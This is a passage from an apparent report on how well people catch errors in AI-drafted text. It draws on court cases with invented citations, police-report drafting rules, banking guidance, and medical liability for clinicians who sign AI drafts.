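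The most obvious way to keep a skill is to use it regularly without help. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often because it was concerned that heavy autopilot use was eroding their ability. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians who use AI scribes write or dictate their own short version of about one note in 20 before looking at the draft. This is meant to reveal what the scribe leaves out, but it also gives clinicians practice in composing notes.

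When the AI is good, working without it leads to more errors. At Penda, AI Consult prevented one treatment error in every 14 visits, so a clinician who worked without it one day a month and saw 28 patients that day would make about two more treatment errors, on average. Fictitious cases avoid that risk but take time away from patients. A third option is to keep the AI but have the clinician work first, as Penda does, so that clinicians practise diagnosing and choosing treatments at every visit. Trainees probably need this order most, because they have not yet learned these skills.

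## What have courts, banks and public bodies learned about checking AI text?

Courts have learned that a signature on a filing does not show that anyone opened the sources, and that an opponent often finds what the signer missed. Most of the documented failures involve invented court decisions, which a lawyer can catch in minutes by looking them up. Public bodies have had similar failures, and California now requires police to keep the AI's first draft of a report so that others can see what the officer changed. US banking supervisors have left generative AI out of their main guidance on models.

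### Mata v. Avianca

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. A 2023 case in New York showed how little checking a lawyer may do before signing. Steven Schwartz, who represented Roberto Mata in an injury suit against the airline Avianca, used ChatGPT to research a brief and cited several decisions that it had invented. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the brief.

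According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), LoDuca read the text for "flow" and grammar before it was filed, but he opened none of the cited decisions because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. Similarly, some physicians in the MedStar simulation edited a draft but left its error in place.

Schwartz had a clearer warning. He searched for the full version of one decision, *Varghese*, and could not find it, but still gave the court its supposed text. He told the court he had thought such cases might be unpublished or hard to access, and had never imagined that ChatGPT could make them up. The text was also suspicious because it began with a claim over one man's death and then described a different man whom an airline had refused to let board.

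Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not locate. Schwartz and LoDuca stood by the cases for another two months. Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the error early.

### Ayinde and the limits of guidance

By 2025 English lawyers had plenty of written warnings about AI, including guidance from the Bar Council, which represents barristers, and from the solicitors' regulator. The Divisional Court then heard two cases together, and Sharp (2025) gave its judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*.

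Frederick Ayinde wanted his local council to house him while it reviewed a decision on his housing needs. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five decisions that do not exist. One carried the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates, so a reader who checked only that the number existed would have found nothing wrong. She also wrote that the law requires a council to provide housing during such a review, but the word in the statute is "may". Looking up the five cases would not have exposed that error. She denied using AI. The court concluded that she had either included the false citations deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, but it did not decide which.

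The law centre that had hired the barrister did not normally check barristers' citations. When the council's solicitor reported that he could not find the five cases, the centre repeatedly asked the barrister for copies but never received them. It then sent the council a dismissive reply that the barrister had drafted, which the supervising solicitor had corrected only by changing "I" and "me" to "we".

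In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank. He researched the law himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on the results without checking them. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to decisions that do not exist, including one that carried the name of the judge dealing with the application. A barrister had seen the documents and advised against the application, but had not pointed out the false citations.

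The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. It also said that guidance alone was "insufficient", so it told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures and warned that it would ask about them in future cases. The court treated a missed check partly as a failure of management, much as INSAG did for nuclear plants.

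Problems continued after the judgment. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one case, also covered by the legal news site Legal Futures in Rose (2026), *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, an error went uncorrected in the prosecution service for more than five months while no opponent could see the text. On 21 April a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a child, and her written record referred three times to a court decision that does not exist. A chief prosecutor confirmed her decision to prosecute six days later. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the child's lawyers received the record only on 7 October. They raised the error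 less than two weeks later. The judges ruled that the error did not affect the outcome.

### Two judges withdraw their orders

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI errors. Both later explained in letters what had gone wrong.

Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on a securities case, against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. An early draft of the opinion then went onto the public docket without the usual review, which has several levels and includes software that checks citations. The defendants' lawyers wrote to the court 22 days later. According to Grassley (2025), the senator who asked Neals for an explanation, they pointed out quotations wrongly attributed to their clients, quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and cases whose outcomes the opinion misstated.

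Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, described almost the same sequence. A law clerk used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary order, and an early version reached the docket without the final review. Wingate replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections.

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| AI user | Intern, using ChatGPT | Law clerk, using Perplexity |
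| Skipped step | Multi-level review and citation check | Final review and citation check |
| Time until challenge or correction | 22 days | 3 days |
| Changes | Written AI ban to replace a verbal one, and a stronger review policy | Review of every draft by a second clerk, with all cited cases printed and attached |

Wingate's second change is more useful for catching invented cases. A clerk cannot print a decision that does not exist, so the clerk would discover the problem before the judge reads the draft. Printing decisions would not catch every error, because the orders also named people who had no part in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. A clerk has to compare the draft with the case file to notice that.

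Neals's written ban is clearer than a verbal one, but the intern had already broken two rules against using AI. Both judges blamed the release of an unreviewed draft, but neither letter describes a control that would stop staff from docketing another. Court software could block an order from being filed until a named reviewer had recorded a completed check. That would prevent a draft from going out by mistake, though a hurried clerk could still record a check without doing it.

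### What the database can and cannot show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material that AI invented. It listed 2,334 cases on 23 November, when the ABA Journal published Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

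The database shows that professionals with a clear duty to check keep filing invented cases, even after well-publicised penalties. In October, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries involving lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026.

We can't calculate an error rate from these figures, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The figures also leave out every invented case that no judge noticed or wrote about. Charlotin acknowledges in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the full number of fake citations must be larger. A rise could mean that lawyers were using AI more, that judges were looking harder, or both.

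The same caution applies to a recent fall in cases. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200. Charlotin largely attributes the fall to better AI models, which is plausible. But the recent figures will grow, because some decisions reach the database late. The database gained 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, when it listed only 117 for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the added cases were from earlier quarters.

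*A Typology of Typos* (Sobel, Liu and Park, 2026) examined millions of ordinary US filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in defective citations after generative AI arrived. About 6 percent of citations were defective in every year, including those before ChatGPT. AI could still have invented citations without noticeably changing that rate. Among a million citations, human error at that rate would produce 60,000 defective ones, and another 1,000 invented by AI would raise the share only to 6.1 percent. Sobel and colleagues also found it very hard to tell AI inventions from human mistakes at that scale. They argue that courts should treat a bad citation the same way whether a person or AI produced it.

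AI can misuse real cases as well as invent them, so fewer invented cases would not necessarily mean fewer errors. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions a court had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A free search tool can show whether a case exists. Someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument, and only a lawyer who knows the client can tell whether the brief concedes too much.

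Text from specialist tools still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Those systems have probably improved since, but according to Vaquill, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit warned in April 2026 that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers.

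### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

A government department that buys a report may assume the supplier has checked it. In 2025 Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book on a subject outside the field of the colleague named as its author. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

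In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127. It also refunded the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but readers of the first version could not have known that the findings would survive correction, because the false references were part of the evidence offered for them.

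Neither Deloitte nor its client caught the errors before publication. Rudge caught them because he happened to know the literature, and a report on a less familiar subject might have gone unchallenged. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes a similar embarrassment at a large rival firm.

Scientific publishing has the same weakness on a much larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a sharp rise in references to works that do not exist, based on an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, and estimates that there were at least 146,932 in 2025. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. Anyone can look up a scientific reference or a court decision, but a paper's readers rarely gain anything by doing so, whereas an opposing lawyer can win a case that way.

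### Police reports and the first draft

Some police forces use LLMs to turn body camera audio into draft reports. Prosecutors use these reports to decide on charges, and officers may rely on them in court months later. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept reports drafted this way. As an example, it cited an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

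California allows AI-drafted police reports under conditions set by SB 524, in force since January 2026. Each report written wholly or partly with AI must disclose that fact, and the officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on.

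The signature alone would leave the public in the same position as the court in *Mata*, with a promise that someone had checked. The draft adds evidence. Suppose an auditor takes 200 signed reports and compares them with the camera footage:

| What the auditor compares | Result |
|---|---|
| First draft with footage | 40 errors made by the AI |
| Final report with first draft | 28 of those errors corrected |
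| Final report with footage | 17 errors, of which 12 came from the AI and 5 from the officer |

The officers caught 28 of the 40 errors, a detection rate of 70 percent. Without the first drafts, the auditor would find the 17 remaining errors but could not tell how many others the officers had caught, or which of the 17 they had added. The figures are invented, but the method needs only the footage and the records that the law requires.

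The auditor cannot check every sentence this way, because footage does not show what the officer smelled, or saw outside the camera's view. SB 524 does not require such an audit, but an agency that deletes its drafts makes one permanently impossible. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that a leading product of this kind, Axon's Draft One, was designed not to keep the original draft.

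Keeping drafts would not settle every question about AI in police work. Bot Mutiny describes an English assault case in which an officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's personal statement and told it to aim for the highest sentence. The appeal judges ruled that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Even a careful review afterwards would not have been enough, because the task itself was wrong.

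### Banks and brokers

US banks have checked their mathematical models for years. Guidance from 2011 called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get changes made. This would suit AI drafts well. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that three federal agencies had replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies' reason, quoted in American Banker, is that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

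The new guidance still covers other AI, and the FDIC expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (*Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). A large bank should therefore apply it to a statistical model that scores loan applicants, but not to an LLM that drafts the letter explaining a refusal. Consumer credit law still requires the bank to give the applicant accurate reasons, but the bank has no model-risk guidance on how to check the draft.

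The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. According to KPMG (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but may criticise a bank if weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies also said in April that they planned to seek public comment on AI, including generative and agentic systems.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, has been more specific. Its 2026 oversight report has a separate section on generative AI, which Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes as a substantial expansion of the previous year's. FINRA suggests that firms test their tools before use and then monitor prompts and outputs. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), FINRA's examples of monitoring are keeping logs of prompts and outputs, tracking the model's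 version, and having people validate the output. For AI agents, FINRA's *GenAI* advises firms to consider where to place a human in the loop.

These are suggestions, but some of FINRA's older rules are binding whatever software a firm uses. For example, a qualified supervisor must approve most material before a firm sends it to more than 25 ordinary investors within 30 days. Firms must also supervise messages to fewer investors, but these generally don't need prior approval. Where a supervisor does approve a text in advance, the logs could allow the same kind of audit as a police force's saved drafts. FINRA does not ask firms to calculate how many errors their supervisors catch. Finance also appears to have no public record of failed checks comparable to Charlotin's database, so medicine can take ideas about record-keeping from finance but little evidence on how well reviewers perform.

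### How the fields compare

Whether an error that passes review is later found depends largely on whether there is a source to check the text against, whether another person has a reason to look, and how soon the error shows.

| Text | Source for checking | Who else looks | When errors surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | Published decisions and laws | Opponent and judge | 2 weeks in *Mata* |
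| Judge's order | Published decisions and the case file | Both parties | 3 and 22 days in the two US cases |
| Prosecutor's internal record | Published decisions and the case file | The defence, once it receives the record | More than 5 months in the English case |
| Consultant's report | The works it cites | Any reader who knows the subject | Weeks after publication in Deloitte's case |
| Police report | Camera footage, for what it captured | The defence, if it contests the case | Possibly never, if the defendant pleads guilty |
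| Letter to a bank customer | Account records and the bank's rules | The customer, auditors and supervisors | No public figures |
| Clinical note or reply | Patient's record and message, and sometimes a recording | The patient or the next clinician, if they look closely | Hours to years, and possibly never |

Court filings do best on all three, yet lawyers still file invented cases. Clinical text does worse. A reviewer can check the wrong dose in the lisinopril draft against the prescription, but may have nothing to check a scribe's note against once the clinic deletes the recording. Nobody stands to gain by finding the error. If the patient's airway swells, the next doctor may attribute the swelling to the drug and never learn that a drafted reply told the patient to keep taking it.

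### What carries over to medicine

The most direct lesson is to put the source in front of the reviewer. Wingate's clerks now do this with printed cases, and source links do the same in a drafting tool. When a source can't be found, as with *Varghese*, staff should treat that as a reason to stop, even if they can think of an innocent explanation.

Hospitals that save first drafts to investigate incidents could also use them to audit reviewers, as a police force could. They would also need to keep the material the model worked from. Medical privacy makes this harder for hospitals than for police, because recordings of consultations are sensitive and costly to protect. A hospital could keep recordings from a random sample of visits, with the patients' consent, and delete them after the audit.

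Medicine has no opposing lawyer to look for errors, so a hospital has to give someone else a reason to check. A pharmacist who compares discharge medicines with the prescriptions already does some of this checking, and patients can help too. In a large US survey that Sigall Bell and colleagues published in 2020, about one in five patients who had read their doctors' notes reported a mistake, and about four in ten of those considered it serious. Those notes predate AI scribes, and patients may misjudge what counts as a mistake, but they know what they told the doctor. A patient reading a reply about their cough can see that it does not mention their lips. This is a weaker safeguard than checking the reply before it is sent, because the patient may take the omission as reassurance.

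Public penalties are a less promising model. Courts can punish a lawyer for citing an invented case because the proof is in the filing. Several judges have imposed lighter penalties on lawyers who promptly admitted the error, or have said they would have done so if the lawyer had admitted it. Hospitals depend much more on staff to report errors that nobody else would find, which is why they need a just culture. US cases have also increased, so there is no sign that fines have solved the problem, although there might have been even more cases without them.

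An opponent also would not help much with omissions, which made up most of the errors in the MedStar scribe test. Avianca's lawyers had every reason to report seven cases that did not exist, but they would have had no reason to mention a strong argument that Mata's brief left out. A hospital that wants a second reader to find missing warnings has to tell that reader to look for them, and provide the patient's message before the draft.

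## Who is accountable when a reviewed output causes harm?

The clinician who signs an AI draft is usually the easiest person for a harmed patient to sue, even if the error began in the software and the hospital pays the compensation. Critics object that this blames the person with the least control over the system. In experiments, mock jurors were harshest on reviewers who overruled an AI that turned out to be right, which gives reviewers a reason not to disagree with the AI.

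### Following one wrong dose through the courts

Suppose the lisinopril patient has a cough but no swelling. The clinician signs an AI-drafted treatment plan that gives the dose as 20 mg a day instead of the prescribed 10 mg. The patient follows the plan, faints when their blood pressure drops, and breaks a hip. Under English law, the patient could sue the clinician, the hospital or the software company.

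To win a negligence claim against the clinician, the patient must prove that the clinician fell below the required standard of care and that this probably caused the injury. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that courts set that standard by asking whether a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the clinician's conduct as proper, and whether that opinion is logically defensible.

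The clinician could point out that most physicians in the MedStar simulation missed each planted error, but this would probably not help, because the test concerns what doctors accept as proper practice, not how often they make mistakes. Few doctors would defend signing a dose without comparing it with the prescription. A clinician can therefore be negligent in law for an error that would not be blameworthy in a just culture.

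Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work, so a hospital may have to pay even if its managers did nothing wrong. This gives the patient a defendant with money, but the court must still find the clinician at fault. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, note that clinicians involved in such incidents can suffer depression and post-traumatic stress, which the employer's payment does not prevent.

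The patient could also claim that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it gave reviewers 30 seconds per draft or never tested whether the tool read the current medication list. That claim requires evidence about staffing and software, and about whether more time would have prevented the injury. Lawton and colleagues expect patients to prefer the claim against the clinician because it is easier to prove. If a hospital tested its reviewers with planted errors and ignored a poor result, the patient could use that as evidence. Some hospitals may therefore avoid testing, although a court could hold that against them too.

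In a product liability claim against the software company, the patient would have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. According to Lawton and colleagues, software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product under England's 1987 product liability law, and courts assess defects as of the time of supply, which leaves out later updates. A clinician or hospital that has paid the patient can ask the company to contribute, but the company may have excluded such claims in its contract.

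### The EU's new product liability rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). The directive covers stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024). A patient in Germany or Ireland could therefore claim against the maker of a drafting tool even if the tool is neither a medical device nor a high-risk system under the AI Act.

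The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December, according to the European Parliament's summary. A tool that a hospital installed last year will generally stay under the old rules unless a later update changes it substantially.

The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may have to show only that a defect is likely.

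The main dispute will probably be over what counts as a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The company could argue that nobody expects a draft to be perfect, and that its instructions told the clinician to check every dose. According to the Directive's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, but courts have yet to decide how many errors make a drafting tool defective. If the patient proves a defect, the company cannot reduce what it owes by pointing to the clinician's missed check.

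These rules do not cover a hospital that only uses the software. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* lists the businesses that can be liable, such as manufacturers, importers and distributors. Each country's negligence law still governs claims against hospitals and clinicians. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make some fault-based claims easier, but has since withdrawn it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers split in October over whether to bring AI liability rules back. Reviving the old text would do little for the patient with the broken hip because, as Berz notes, it treated a clinician's decision to act on AI advice as raising no special difficulty.

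### What US medical boards expect

A US physician can also face a state medical board, which can restrict or withdraw a licence whether or not the patient sues. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents these boards, adopted guidance on AI in April 2024. Under this guidance, physicians are ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for harm that results. They should be able to explain why they followed an AI's recommendation, and should document their reasons if they depart from it.

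The guidance does not bind the boards, but it makes it hard for a clinician to blame the software. In the lisinopril case, pointing to the 20 mg dose in the draft would not count as a rationale. The Federation's position is reasonable for a physician who chose the tool and had time to check its output, but it is harder to defend for one whose employer installed the tool and scheduled 40 drafts in 20 minutes.

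### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. Many accounts blamed the operators, even though the light in the control room showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close the valve.

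Lawton and colleagues apply the idea to medicine and call the clinician a "liability sink". They compare clinicians with drivers who must take over from a car's automation at any moment. They write that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at an English hospital trust, listed being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

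In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them. These policies can then do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and to blame front-line staff when it fails. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review before adoption. A clinic could meet the second requirement by testing whether reviewers catch planted errors, but a job description for the reviewer would not be enough.

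In the BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop* that responsibility for AI safety is also moving from developers to doctors in medicine. This model assumes that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch a complex system's errors, but the evidence from planted errors counts against that assumption. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, adds that giving the physician final responsibility poorly reflects how modern medicine works. A legal or policy expert interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared relying on physicians this way to a football team that sends "everybody off the field except the goalie".

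Abulibdeh and colleagues make three proposals in their Lancet article:

- Clinicians should treat the AI as one voice in their deliberations.
- Communities should own part of the governance of medical AI, with authority to suspend harmful systems.
- Liability should move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

The first proposal would help most with diagnosis and treatment choices, which require deliberation. Catching a wrong dose only requires comparing it with the prescription. A community body could notice that drafts for patients with limited English leave out warnings, but it would meet too rarely to stop an individual bad plan. The third proposal applies most directly to the broken hip. The software company can reduce the number of wrong drafts and the hospital can give clinicians more time to check them, while the clinician can only try to catch the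 next error. Making the two organisations pay would give them a stronger reason to act, though they might not choose the measures that help patients most.

### The case for a named professional

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue in Annals of Internal Medicine that a clinician must take responsibility for the decision. As UVA Research News summarises their reasoning, a diagnosis may have a correct answer, but choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Good doctors often depart from the guideline, and someone has to answer for that. A clinician who is accountable for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

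This argument does not depend on the clinician being more accurate than the AI, so it would still hold if evidence showed that AI alone does better. But it is a claim about motives, and Parsons and Rodman offer no measurements of whether accountable clinicians catch more errors. Fear of blame can also lead clinicians to order unnecessary tests or hide mistakes.

Parsons and Rodman also argue that ownership "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in its outcome, which puts them closer to the critics than they first appear. Many review schemes fail this condition. A clinician who approves 40 drafts in 20 minutes has a stake in the outcomes but little chance to reason about each decision.

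Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating accountability as one thing. A named clinician can explain the decision to the patient and correct it, while the hospital and the software company pay for the broken hip. A medical board can reserve discipline for recklessness.

### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a public verdict, so researchers ask laypeople to judge invented ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a bleed in a patient's brain. The mistake was always the same, but participants received different information about an AI system.

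| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The error rate was the share of the AI's negative results that were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people assume AI is perfect until they see its error rate.

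The same team then tested whether the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (53 percent) sided with the patient.

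The second radiologist was no more accurate and missed the bleed twice. A hospital that introduced double reading could therefore lower its legal risk without catching more errors. This is a real possibility because physicians who judged first in the heart-sound trial did no better overall. Double reading also takes longer, as Bernstein told AJMC (2026).

### Judging treatment decisions

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged a physician's decision about chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, who came to harm after the treatment. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful physicians could have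 made the same decision. The experiment repeated one from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and added German participants because German courts rely on medical experts rather than juries.

| AI's advice and physician's response | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
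| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | About 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

The paper misprints one average for the German physicians, and the 6.1 here is an estimate from its confidence interval.

A physician who rejected standard advice also gave a nonstandard dose, so the low ratings in the second row reflect both choices. Comparing decisions with the same dose separates their effects. US adults rated each dose 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it, so agreeing with the AI made the physician's decision look more reasonable with either dose.

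The effect was modest, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of the US participants, mainly for failing attention checks or not finishing. Participants in both this study and the radiology experiments read a short text alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

### Blame for the hospital

The experiments with jurors were about the physician, but Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, asked how much responsibility people would assign to the hospital after a missed diagnosis. In their second study, 602 participants rated the hospital's responsibility at 5.59 on average when the AI had worked alone and 4.82 when a physician had.

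When a physician reviewed the AI's output, the hospital's rating was 5.38, not significantly below the rating for the AI alone. Only closer collaboration lowered it, to 4.87, about the same as for a physician alone. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes this collaboration as physicians combining the AI's input with their own independent assessment.

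These results complicate the idea of a moral crumple zone. A hospital that adds a sign-off step mainly to protect its reputation may gain little from it. But the study did not measure how much participants blamed the physician, so it does not show whether the physician absorbed blame that belonged to others. Participants also said they were more likely to take legal action when AI was involved, although such statements are a weak guide to how many people would sue.

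### The reviewer who disagrees

Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. An endocrinologist who overrules it has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and could be sued if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

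Suppose this happens 100 times and three of the nodules are cancers (these figures are invented). An endocrinologist who always overrules the AI spares 97 patients a needless biopsy but delays diagnosis for the other three, who then have strong grounds to complain. Always following the AI would give 97 patients a needless biopsy, but probably few of them would sue. The endocrinologist's legal risk therefore favours the biopsy, whereas the better policy for patients depends on how harmful the biopsies and delays are. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to anxiety and follow-up tests for patients.

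This incentive works against the purpose of review, because a reviewer who never disagrees cannot correct anything. English law is more lenient than the mock jurors were. Berz argues that doctors have no general duty to follow an AI, however accurate it is on average. A duty could arise if a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) endorsed the tool, the patient fell within the tool's intended use, and the doctor could understand the basis for its output. Even then, a doctor could reject the advice for a good clinical reason.

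Following the AI is not a complete defence either. A doctor who accepts an output that contradicts the patient's test results may be negligent. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* considers a doctor in Japan who withdraws a correct finding to match the AI. Japan's health ministry has defined AI as a tool since 2018 and leaves final responsibility for diagnosis with the physician.

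Some hospitals make the reviewer's position harder. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a Shenzhen hospital's policy that makes clinicians liable for any harm that results from overriding a correct AI recommendation. The policy makes no exception for a reasonable judgement that proves wrong. It also makes the developer liable for proven design flaws and the hospital responsible for training and logs, so it assigns responsibility more clearly than most policies do.

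The bind is usually weaker for drafted text, because a clinician who changes a dose from 20 mg to 10 mg can point to the prescription. The endocrinologist has only professional judgement to set against the AI's output.

### Sharing the cost

One remedy is to divide the cost among everyone who contributed to the harm. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for clinicians and software companies to pay into a shared insurance scheme. Berz suggests that lawmakers consider proportionate liability, in which each party pays for its share of the harm.

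The choice of liability rule matters if one party cannot pay. Suppose the broken hip leads to damages of £200,000, and a court finds the software company 40 percent responsible and the hospital 60 percent, but the company is bankrupt. Under the usual English rule, the patient can recover the full amount from the hospital, whereas under proportionate liability the patient would receive only £120,000.

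A no-fault scheme, which Berz also mentions, would compensate the patient without finding anyone at fault. New Zealand already does this for many injuries caused by treatment. Clinicians would have less reason to hide errors, but hospitals and software companies would also have less reason to prevent them unless their payments into the scheme rose with the harm they caused.

### Duties to provide time and training

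Compensation comes after an injury, whereas a legal duty on hospitals to give reviewers enough time and training could prevent some injuries. It would also make claims against hospitals easier to prove. At present, the patient needs experts to argue about whether 30 seconds was enough. If a rule required at least two minutes for any draft that changes a medicine, the patient could use the clinic's schedule to show that the reviewer had less time than that.

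The EU AI Act's duty to support overseers sets no minimum review time, but for high-risk systems the duty may still matter in court once it takes effect. Berz notes that in Germany a patient can sometimes claim damages when someone breaks a law meant to protect people like them. A fixed minimum would be too long for some drafts and too short for others, and managers might treat it as the normal allowance.

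### Records of what the reviewer saw

A fair judgement also depends on what the clinician's screen showed. If the software displayed an outdated medication list showing 20 mg, a careful clinician could have compared the draft with the list and found that they matched. The fault would then lie mostly with the software or the hospital. If the screen showed the current prescription for 10 mg, the clinician has much more to explain, even though the signed plan looks the same in both cases.

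A hospital would therefore need to save the original draft and the sources and warnings displayed with it, and to record how many other drafts were waiting. A clinician who signed after 15 seconds looks less negligent if the log also shows that the hospital had assigned 80 drafts to a 20-minute session.

Missing records can count against the party that should have kept them. Berz describes an English case in which an employer had not taken required noise measurements, so the court judged the worker's evidence more favourably. In another case, a court refused to hold a missing call log against a party because nobody had a duty to keep it. If hospitals had a clear duty to keep AI drafts, courts could hold missing drafts against them.

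The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A patient in England usually has three years to bring an injury claim, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence before it knew anyone had been harmed.
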